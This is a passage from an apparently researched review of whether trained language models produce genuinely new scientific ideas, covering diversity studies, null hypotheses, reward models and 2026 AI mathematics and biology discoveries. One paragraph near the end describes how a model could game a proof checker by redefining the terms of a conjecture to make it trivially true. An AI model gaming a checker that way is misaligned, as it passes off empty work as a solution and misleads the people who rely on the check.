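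Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on bridging far more often than the human papers did, even though it scored slightly better at identifying a specific bottleneck and avoiding generic phrasing, so weak ideas alone don't explain the difference.

Synthesis can also involve conceptual change. Einstein's 1905 paper reconciled the principle of relativity with a constant speed of light, so an annotator could fairly label it as synthesis. But the reconciliation required a new definition of simultaneity, which made it more than a combination of existing ideas. The labels don't distinguish this kind of synthesis from a proposal to join two algorithms.

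A result from Tang and Yang bears more directly on consensus framings. They had a model check whether each AI idea contained a research question or method absent from the five seed papers. Only 10.5% had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in the natural sciences and engineering. These results suggest that models usually keep an existing research question and propose a new method for answering it.

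The 10.5% figure is rough, though. As a check, Tang and Yang had language models produce three other sets of annotations, and all three agreed on 74.0% of the labels for research questions. That is only slightly above the roughly 72% expected if three annotators each marked a random 10.5% of ideas as having a new question. The study also gives no corresponding figure for human papers. Many of those presumably also answer an existing question by a new method, as most research does.

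Two other studies found a similar pattern, in which models agreed with researchers more on what to study than on how to study it. Zhong and colleagues found that AI proposals were far more likely to share a human paper's problem or motivation than its approach or research plan. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), generated ideas fully matched the human paper on 24% of checklist items about the problem, but on only 5% of items about the research gap, the motivation or the method. The two studies' results differ on motivation. Models agreed with researchers on the problem partly because the papers given to the models usually state it.

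### Whether reasoning widens the range

Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models range more widely, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. Chen and colleagues tested two models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's share of bridging ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 52.2% to 59.1%. Both models also used synthesis more often and spread their ideas less evenly over the categories.

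The comparison by Chen and colleagues is the better test of reasoning itself because it keeps the model the same. Bao and colleagues compared different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, which differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so their result could reflect something else about how developers made the reasoning models. However, Chen and colleagues tested only two models, and neither is among the strongest.

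Both findings could also be true, because the teams measured different things. If a model proposed combining ten different pairs of techniques, its proposals would be far apart in an embedding space, but all would count as bridging. Reasoning might give a model more specific material for each proposal while making it rely more on one recipe, which would also fit the results of Parikh's census.

### Null hypotheses

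Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which predict no effect, no difference or no relationship. They trained a classifier to recognise explicit ones, such as a claim that a treatment has no effect on survival. Scientists proposed null hypotheses infrequently, but all 26 models proposed them even less often. The models included two research agents, which could search the web for earlier findings that might make a null hypothesis interesting.

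Bao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to publication bias. Scientists often leave negative results unpublished, so few appear in training data. The data also lacks the abandoned notebooks and failed experiments that teach researchers what doesn't work. This explanation puts the fault in the pretraining data, so even a model with a perfect training objective would learn the same bias.

Publication bias can't be the whole explanation, because the human hypotheses in this comparison also came from papers. A model that matched the scientific literature should propose null hypotheses about as often as papers do, even if papers report too few of them. Something else must have lowered the models' rate further, unless the preprints contained more null hypotheses than the models' training text. Later training could have done this by making common kinds of hypothesis even more common in the models'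 output.

The form of the question could also have led the models to propose fewer null hypotheses. One puzzle in the study is why loans with joint liability, where all members of a group are responsible if one defaults, have higher repayment rates than individual loans. An answer that joint liability makes no difference would reject the premise. The authors' hypotheses came from their full papers, which may include side questions where a null hypothesis fits better. The authors also usually knew their results when they wrote the paper, whereas the models had no results to consider.

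To see whether AI use is affecting published science, Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science for null claims. The share of papers without null claims had been falling, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The increase was larger in medicine, where AI use is more common. The timing fits their explanation that AI suppresses null results, but other changes in scientific publishing after 2022 could have had the same effect. They also ran a simulation in which suppressing null results reduced a field's knowledge. The simulation shows why suppression would matter, but it can't show that AI causes the suppression, because it assumes so from the start.

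### What scientists and reward models favour

Bao and colleagues then asked the papers' authors to judge the AI hypotheses. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it. Scientists saw only the five most distinct hypotheses for their paper, so their ratings provide little evidence of how repetitive the models were.

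Scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered them less novel. According to the fitted model, if an AI hypothesis's embedding similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis were 0.1 higher, the scientist would rate it about 0.3 points lower for novelty, 0.2 higher for feasibility and 0.3 higher for probability. Willingness to adopt it would rise by about 0.23 points in total, about 0.13 of which those ratings do not explain. A one-point increase in an idea's rated probability raised willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as a one-point increase in its rated novelty.

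This differs from typicality bias, because the ideas resembled the rater's own work rather than common text. A scientist who defended an unusual definition would presumably favour ideas that used it. But a model trained on such ratings would learn to suit its raters, and most scientists use their field's established definitions.

Ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability were lowest in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do poorly where scholars disagree about the objects of study, because there is no consensus to imitate. That would matter for questions of definition, but social scientists may also have rated more strictly. Each scientist rated only AI hypotheses about their own paper, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

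Bao and colleagues also used the ratings to test reward models. They took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently and checked whether a reward model gave the higher score to the one the scientist preferred. On novelty, three leading reward models did so 47%, 49% and 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A reward model at chance gives an assistant little reward or penalty for proposing ideas that scientists find novel. If these three reward models had strongly favoured familiar scientific ideas, they would have picked the less novel hypothesis most of the time and scored well below 50%. The result is therefore mild evidence against such a bias. It's only mild because the models also did little better than chance on feasibility and probability, which suggests that they can't judge scientific hypotheses.

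Reward models can learn to judge novelty better. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scientists' ratings, and it identified the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. Using such a model in training might encourage more novel ideas, though the language model would still learn today's standards of novelty.

### Causes other than training

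The seed literature is the most obvious alternative explanation. A model asked to base a new idea on five papers will probably stay near them, whatever its training. Blending papers also reduces variety. If a field's papers are placed along a line from 1 to 9, a model that blends papers at 2 and 8 ends up at 5, and so does a model that blends papers at 3 and 7.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) found that ideas stayed concentrated around a fixed set of papers even when the model reasoned first. When ideas from several sets of papers were pooled, they were 2.5% to 5.9% more diverse than ideas generated without any literature for four of the five ways of choosing papers, and 6.6% less diverse for the fifth. These differences are similar in size to the 7.5% gap that Tang and Yang found between models and people, so the choice of papers may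 matter a great deal.

Chen and colleagues' task also invited bridging, because their prompt told models to identify gaps across the papers they were given, and a natural response is to propose connecting those papers. The researchers tried other wordings and found the same preference. They also replaced the abstracts with summaries of the full papers, which moved both models they tested slightly further from the human pattern. The lack of detail in abstracts is therefore unlikely to explain the preference, but in every version the model had to build an idea from a handful of papers.

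The human side of each comparison has problems too. In Tang and Yang's study, a follow-on paper might cite one of the five seeds in passing but otherwise concern something else, which would make human research seem to move further from the seeds. In Chen and colleagues' study, the researchers used the human papers to choose the earlier literature, so the models had to find an idea in a set of papers selected around someone else's idea.

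Human researchers also had experiments and feedback, which the models usually lacked. A researcher may start by combining two methods, discover that one part produces all of the improvement, and publish a paper about replacing that part. Chen and colleagues would then label the idea a replacement, although it began as a synthesis. Referees may also have rejected many ordinary combinations. Bridging may therefore have motivated a much larger share of researchers' first ideas than the 12.1% found among published papers.

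The comparison is also uneven because the human collections pool thousands of authors with different training, equipment and interests, while a single model supplies thousands of AI ideas. One researcher who wrote 11,683 proposals would probably favour certain approaches too. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, compared with 0.554 for AI ideas overall. That difference is about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers, so a mixture of these five models would still be narrower than a mixture of human authors.

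Prompting one model with different personas may help more. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary personas recovered most of the diversity found among different people's first ideas. The model's weights stayed the same, so some of the gap in diversity between models and people comes from giving a model the same prompt thousands of times.

### Ideas that change a term

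None of these measures can detect a redefinition. Keywords are the least suitable, because a paper that redefines "planet" will still have "planet" as a keyword, while a paper that invents a fashionable name for an old technique would count as more novel. Embeddings can also miss a disagreement over a definition, and Tang and Yang's summaries may make this worse. If an idea depends on an unusual definition, a model asked for its research question and methods may restate it in ordinary terms and leave out the definition.

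Chen and colleagues categorize contributions by purpose and form, with no category for changing a concept. A proposal to redefine uncertainty might count as a missing explanation, a contradiction or a formal derivation, depending on how it was written. The researchers already have ideas from both people and models, so they could add a label for conceptual changes and count how often each group proposes them.

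A null hypothesis denies a claim without changing its terms, which makes it different from a heterodox redefinition, although the two may look close because both reject something people expect. For the loans with joint liability, a null hypothesis would be that group responsibility has no effect on repayment. A redefinition might count a loan as repaid only if the borrower didn't take out another loan to pay it off. That could change which lenders appear successful even if everyone agreed about what had been paid.

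Physics before 1905 shows that scientists can accept a null result without giving up their field's established concepts. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the earth's motion through the ether on the speed of light and found essentially none. Lorentz accepted their result and explained it by proposing that moving bodies contract, but he kept the ether and true time. A model could likewise propose more null hypotheses while staying entirely within a field's established concepts.

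### The missing comparison of training stages

To find out what training contributes, researchers would have to give the same ideation task to a base model and to its later versions after SFT and preference tuning. No one seems to have published that comparison. Bao and colleagues used only instruction-following models, and the other two teams compared finished models that differed in developer, size and training data.

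Several studies come close. *Debate as Reward* (2026) compares ideas from a Qwen model before and after further SFT and reinforcement learning, but the starting model had already been through assistant training. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) also follows a model through SFT and reinforcement learning on research ideation. It aims to make the model better at turning literature into ideas, and it mainly compares the quality of proposals.

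*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares models after SFT and after DPO, but it tests summaries rather than research ideas. When a Llama model trained on one kind of text summarised news articles, its semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO. When the training also included SFT on news articles, diversity was 0.30 with or without DPO. Because the effect of preference tuning varied this much between training setups, it is risky to assume that the results for summaries apply to research ideas.

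Other experiments show that further training can widen the range of a model's ideas. *Structure Liberates* (2026) compares models trained on reconstructions of how real papers developed from the work they cited with models trained on a teacher model's open-ended explorations. The models trained on reconstructions produced more diverse and novel research. The paper attributes this to the many different ways real papers depart from earlier work, whereas the explorations all reflect the habits of a single teacher. This supports the view that SFT narrows models largely through the examples developers choose.

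Reinforcement learning can also increase variety when it rewards variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewarded a model for answers that differed from its other answers to the same prompt, provided they were good enough. Across 100 requests for a shade of blue, the model gave 18 different shades before this training and 40 after. Semantic diversity also rose by 155.5% on a group of open-ended tasks that included scientific ideation, though part of that rise is to be expected because the reward was itself based on embedding distance. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), all the models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than an untuned Qwen3-8B for the diversity of their research paradigms, but several scored lower for the diversity of their contributions.

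Olmo 3 would be a good model for the missing comparison because its developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers could show every copy the same few human-written proposals and have it write the next one. They could run the test with and without seed papers to measure how much the papers anchor the ideas. For a fair human comparison, several researchers could propose ideas from the same papers before doing any experiments. Experts who don't know where the ideas came from would then mark which ones changed the meaning of an established term.

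Such changes are probably rare, so the test would need many ideas. If 1% of the base model's coherent proposals redefined a term and later training reduced this to 0.3%, researchers would need about 2,000 proposals from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

The same data could show where the preference for bridging begins. If the base model already used bridging for half of its ideas, later training couldn't be the main cause. If the share jumped after SFT, researchers could repeat that stage with examples from a wider range of sources. If it jumped after preference tuning, they could repeat the tuning once with human judgments and once with AI judgments to see whether people's preferences were responsible.

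## What documented AI discoveries show about new concepts

The strongest version of the complaint is that trained models can only restate what is already established. One verified counterexample would refute this, even though nobody has compared the research ideas of models at different stages of training. Individual cases can't show how often models produce something new. By autumn 2026 there were several candidate counterexamples, most of them in mathematics.

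### Open problems from Paul Erdős

The twentieth-century mathematician Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures from the website that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets.

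One of these results disproved a 1931 conjecture by Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, and the largest number in the second is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of $n$ numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best known construction had reduced the fraction to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes.

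Another result went against expectations. In mathematics, a graph is a network of points joined by edges. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours to give joined points different colours, even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours always suffice under a strict enough version of "very close".

The models could not have copied these answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists June 2026 as the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested, and all the solutions came later. Astra therefore did more than restate established results, and it sometimes contradicted what experts believed.

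The concepts in the questions stayed the same, though. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, open since 1962, is short enough for readers to see which part was new. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points. For example, any graph with 10 points and 11 edges must contain every tree with four points.

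Astra's proof takes every possible ordering of the graph's points and counts the points joined to whichever one comes first. Each point comes first in $(n-1)!$ orderings, and each edge has two ends, so a graph with $m$ edges gives a total of $2m(n-1)!$. An inductive argument then shows that if some tree with $k$ points is missing, the total is at most $(k-2)n!$. Dividing both by $2(n-1)!$ gives

$$m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2},$$

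so a graph with more edges than this must contain the tree. The inventive step was deciding what to count. "Graph", "edge" and "tree" mean what they meant in 1962.

Astra's solutions were also fairly varied. It disproved the colouring conjecture in all six attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. That is more variety than the studies of metaphors might lead one to expect, although the attempts used different budgets and agent configurations, which may have contributed to it. Some of the change in point of view came from a human reader. While working through the disproof of the 1931 conjecture, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, because he found that more natural.

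### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 42% of the main results, perhaps because OpenAI was still adding formal proofs. The same article reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of its 68 Erdős conjectures as solved, many of them in this release.

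Even a proof that passes Lean needs human checking. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. The Lean proof can also differ from the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes such a case, OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen studied the solution and found that the two proofs did not correspond, though Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution.

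Some of the October results may be very important. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich on one of the proofs: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". But his praise is for a theorem and doesn't settle whether the model introduced a new concept.

Before the release, 28 winners of that medal warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. At least one AI solution did contribute a technique. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution drew on a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. This is good evidence that a model can change how specialists work, though they adopted a method rather than a new meaning for an old term.

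### A disputed enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the best-known biology case of that year, in which Claude agents found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents were looking for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching 1.94 billion groups of similar protein sequences and picked 20 of some 3,500 candidates for closer study. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that their instructions never mentioned repeats. One agent, reading raw DNA as text, noticed a short sequence recurring at regular intervals near the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature before reporting them.

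Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) adds that a 2021 paper had already identified such an enzyme, but had not described the repeats or a partner gene beside them. The claimed novelty was therefore the combination of enzyme, repeats and partner gene. Nobody knows what the system does, and Anthropic had not shown that the enzyme is active. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang read a draft and called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", but the work has not been peer reviewed. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, some outside experts described the finding as early and incremental.

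Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. The group had not published the finding, but he had shared drafts with Claude while using it for work. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication. Mestre's account makes it more likely that the system is real, since another group reports finding it, but weakens the claim that Claude found it first.

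In a test in Anthropic's preprint, seven Claude models received the DNA directly in the prompt, and the four most capable detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, partly because it often didn't read a long enough stretch. These results make it plausible that an agent noticed the pattern without having learned about Mestre's work, but they don't show how the agents came to examine this family of enzymes among thousands.

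The term "reverse transcriptase" kept its meaning, regardless of who saw the repeats first. Anthropic's scientists introduced a new category, array-associated reverse transcriptases, defined by the enzyme and the repeats next to it. Mestre's group already called the same systems "jumbotrons". The agent did notice something outside its instructions, which is a step toward proposing a concept unasked. CRISPR began as an unexplained row of repeats, and biologists needed further work to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

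### What a checkable goal can reward

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where verification is relatively fast. Fast verification makes a model's preference for common approaches less of an obstacle. Suppose a problem can be solved only with an unusual argument that a model tries in 1% of its attempts. Over 300 independent attempts, the model has about a 95% chance of trying that argument at least once. If it completes the argument correctly, the checker accepts the proof however strange it looks, and the failed attempts cost only money. At $300 per attempt, all 300 would cost $90,000. These discoveries are therefore compatible with a strong bias toward common approaches in a model's ordinary answers.

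The checker for the Erdős problems rejects any submission that changes a definition the conjecture depends on, because a model could otherwise cheat. In the 1931 problem, a model could redefine the permitted sets so that each contained only one number. Then $n$ would always be 1 and the largest number would always be at least half of $2^n$, which would make the conjecture trivially true. The checker can't distinguish a trick like this from a redefinition that would improve the subject, so it rejects both.

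A Lean proof can introduce new definitions as long as it doesn't change the terms of the question. Search with a checker could therefore indirectly reward a new concept that made a hard proof possible, but it doesn't reward arguing that the question used the wrong concept.

Another Erdős problem left open the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of numbers up to $N$ that belong to the set as $N$ grows, but this share doesn't always approach a single value. For numbers whose first digit is 1, it keeps swinging between about 11% and 56%. Mathematicians can require the share to approach a single value, or use the highest or lowest level to which it keeps returning. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI agent disproved the version that requires a single value and proved the version that uses the highest level. The version that uses the lowest level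 remains open. Lean could check each proof, but it can't determine which meaning of density makes the most interesting question.

The value of a redefinition usually becomes clear only in later use, for example when it simplifies many proofs or connects separate results. Researchers could measure some of this value by giving a model a library of known theorems and rewarding it for definitions that shorten the proofs of theorems it has not seen. But someone would still have to decide whether shorter proofs justified changing the meaning of a familiar word.

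### Whether specialists have adopted a model's definition

None of the reports on these discoveries describes a definition that a model introduced and specialists then adopted. That is weak evidence that models can't produce one, because most of the proofs are very recent and hard to read, and a useful definition could have gone unnoticed. Many of the October papers run to more than 100 pages. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

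The mathematicians' published comments mostly concern techniques, questions and understanding. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, formulating a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. A model that proves a long-standing conjecture may well have formulated such lemmas along the way, and so done some of the harder work too. Litt's remark therefore suggests examining the proofs as well as the theorems.

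Lean would make it fairly easy to check whether mathematicians adopt definitions from AI proofs. Mathematicians share a library of Lean definitions and theorems called Mathlib, and new proofs build on it. Researchers could list the definitions that first appeared in AI proofs and see after a year or two which ones mathematicians had added to Mathlib or used in unrelated work.

### Selected successes and undisclosed attempts

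Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. OpenAI did say it had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and 372 groups of results is about 9% of that. But this isn't a reliable success rate, because OpenAI selected the results it considered significant and some may contain errors. It also hasn't disclosed which problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom reported all their attempts, including the failures, and Astra's five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total for computing.

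Specialists can also find that a result is less new than it first seemed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Reusing published ideas is normal in mathematics, but without citations, readers can't tell how much the model added.

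The amount of human guidance is often unclear too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, which would leave little room for human guidance. But people chose the problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

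The model behind the October results is unreleased, so outsiders can't repeat the work or compare the model with its base model. The results therefore can't show whether preference tuning made unusual arguments rarer or whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made them more common.

Announcements also favour successes that are easy to state and verify. A company can say that its model settled a conjecture from 1931, and others can check the proof. If a model suggested a better definition of a familiar term in an ordinary conversation, the user might not recognise its value, and the company would have no solved problem to report.
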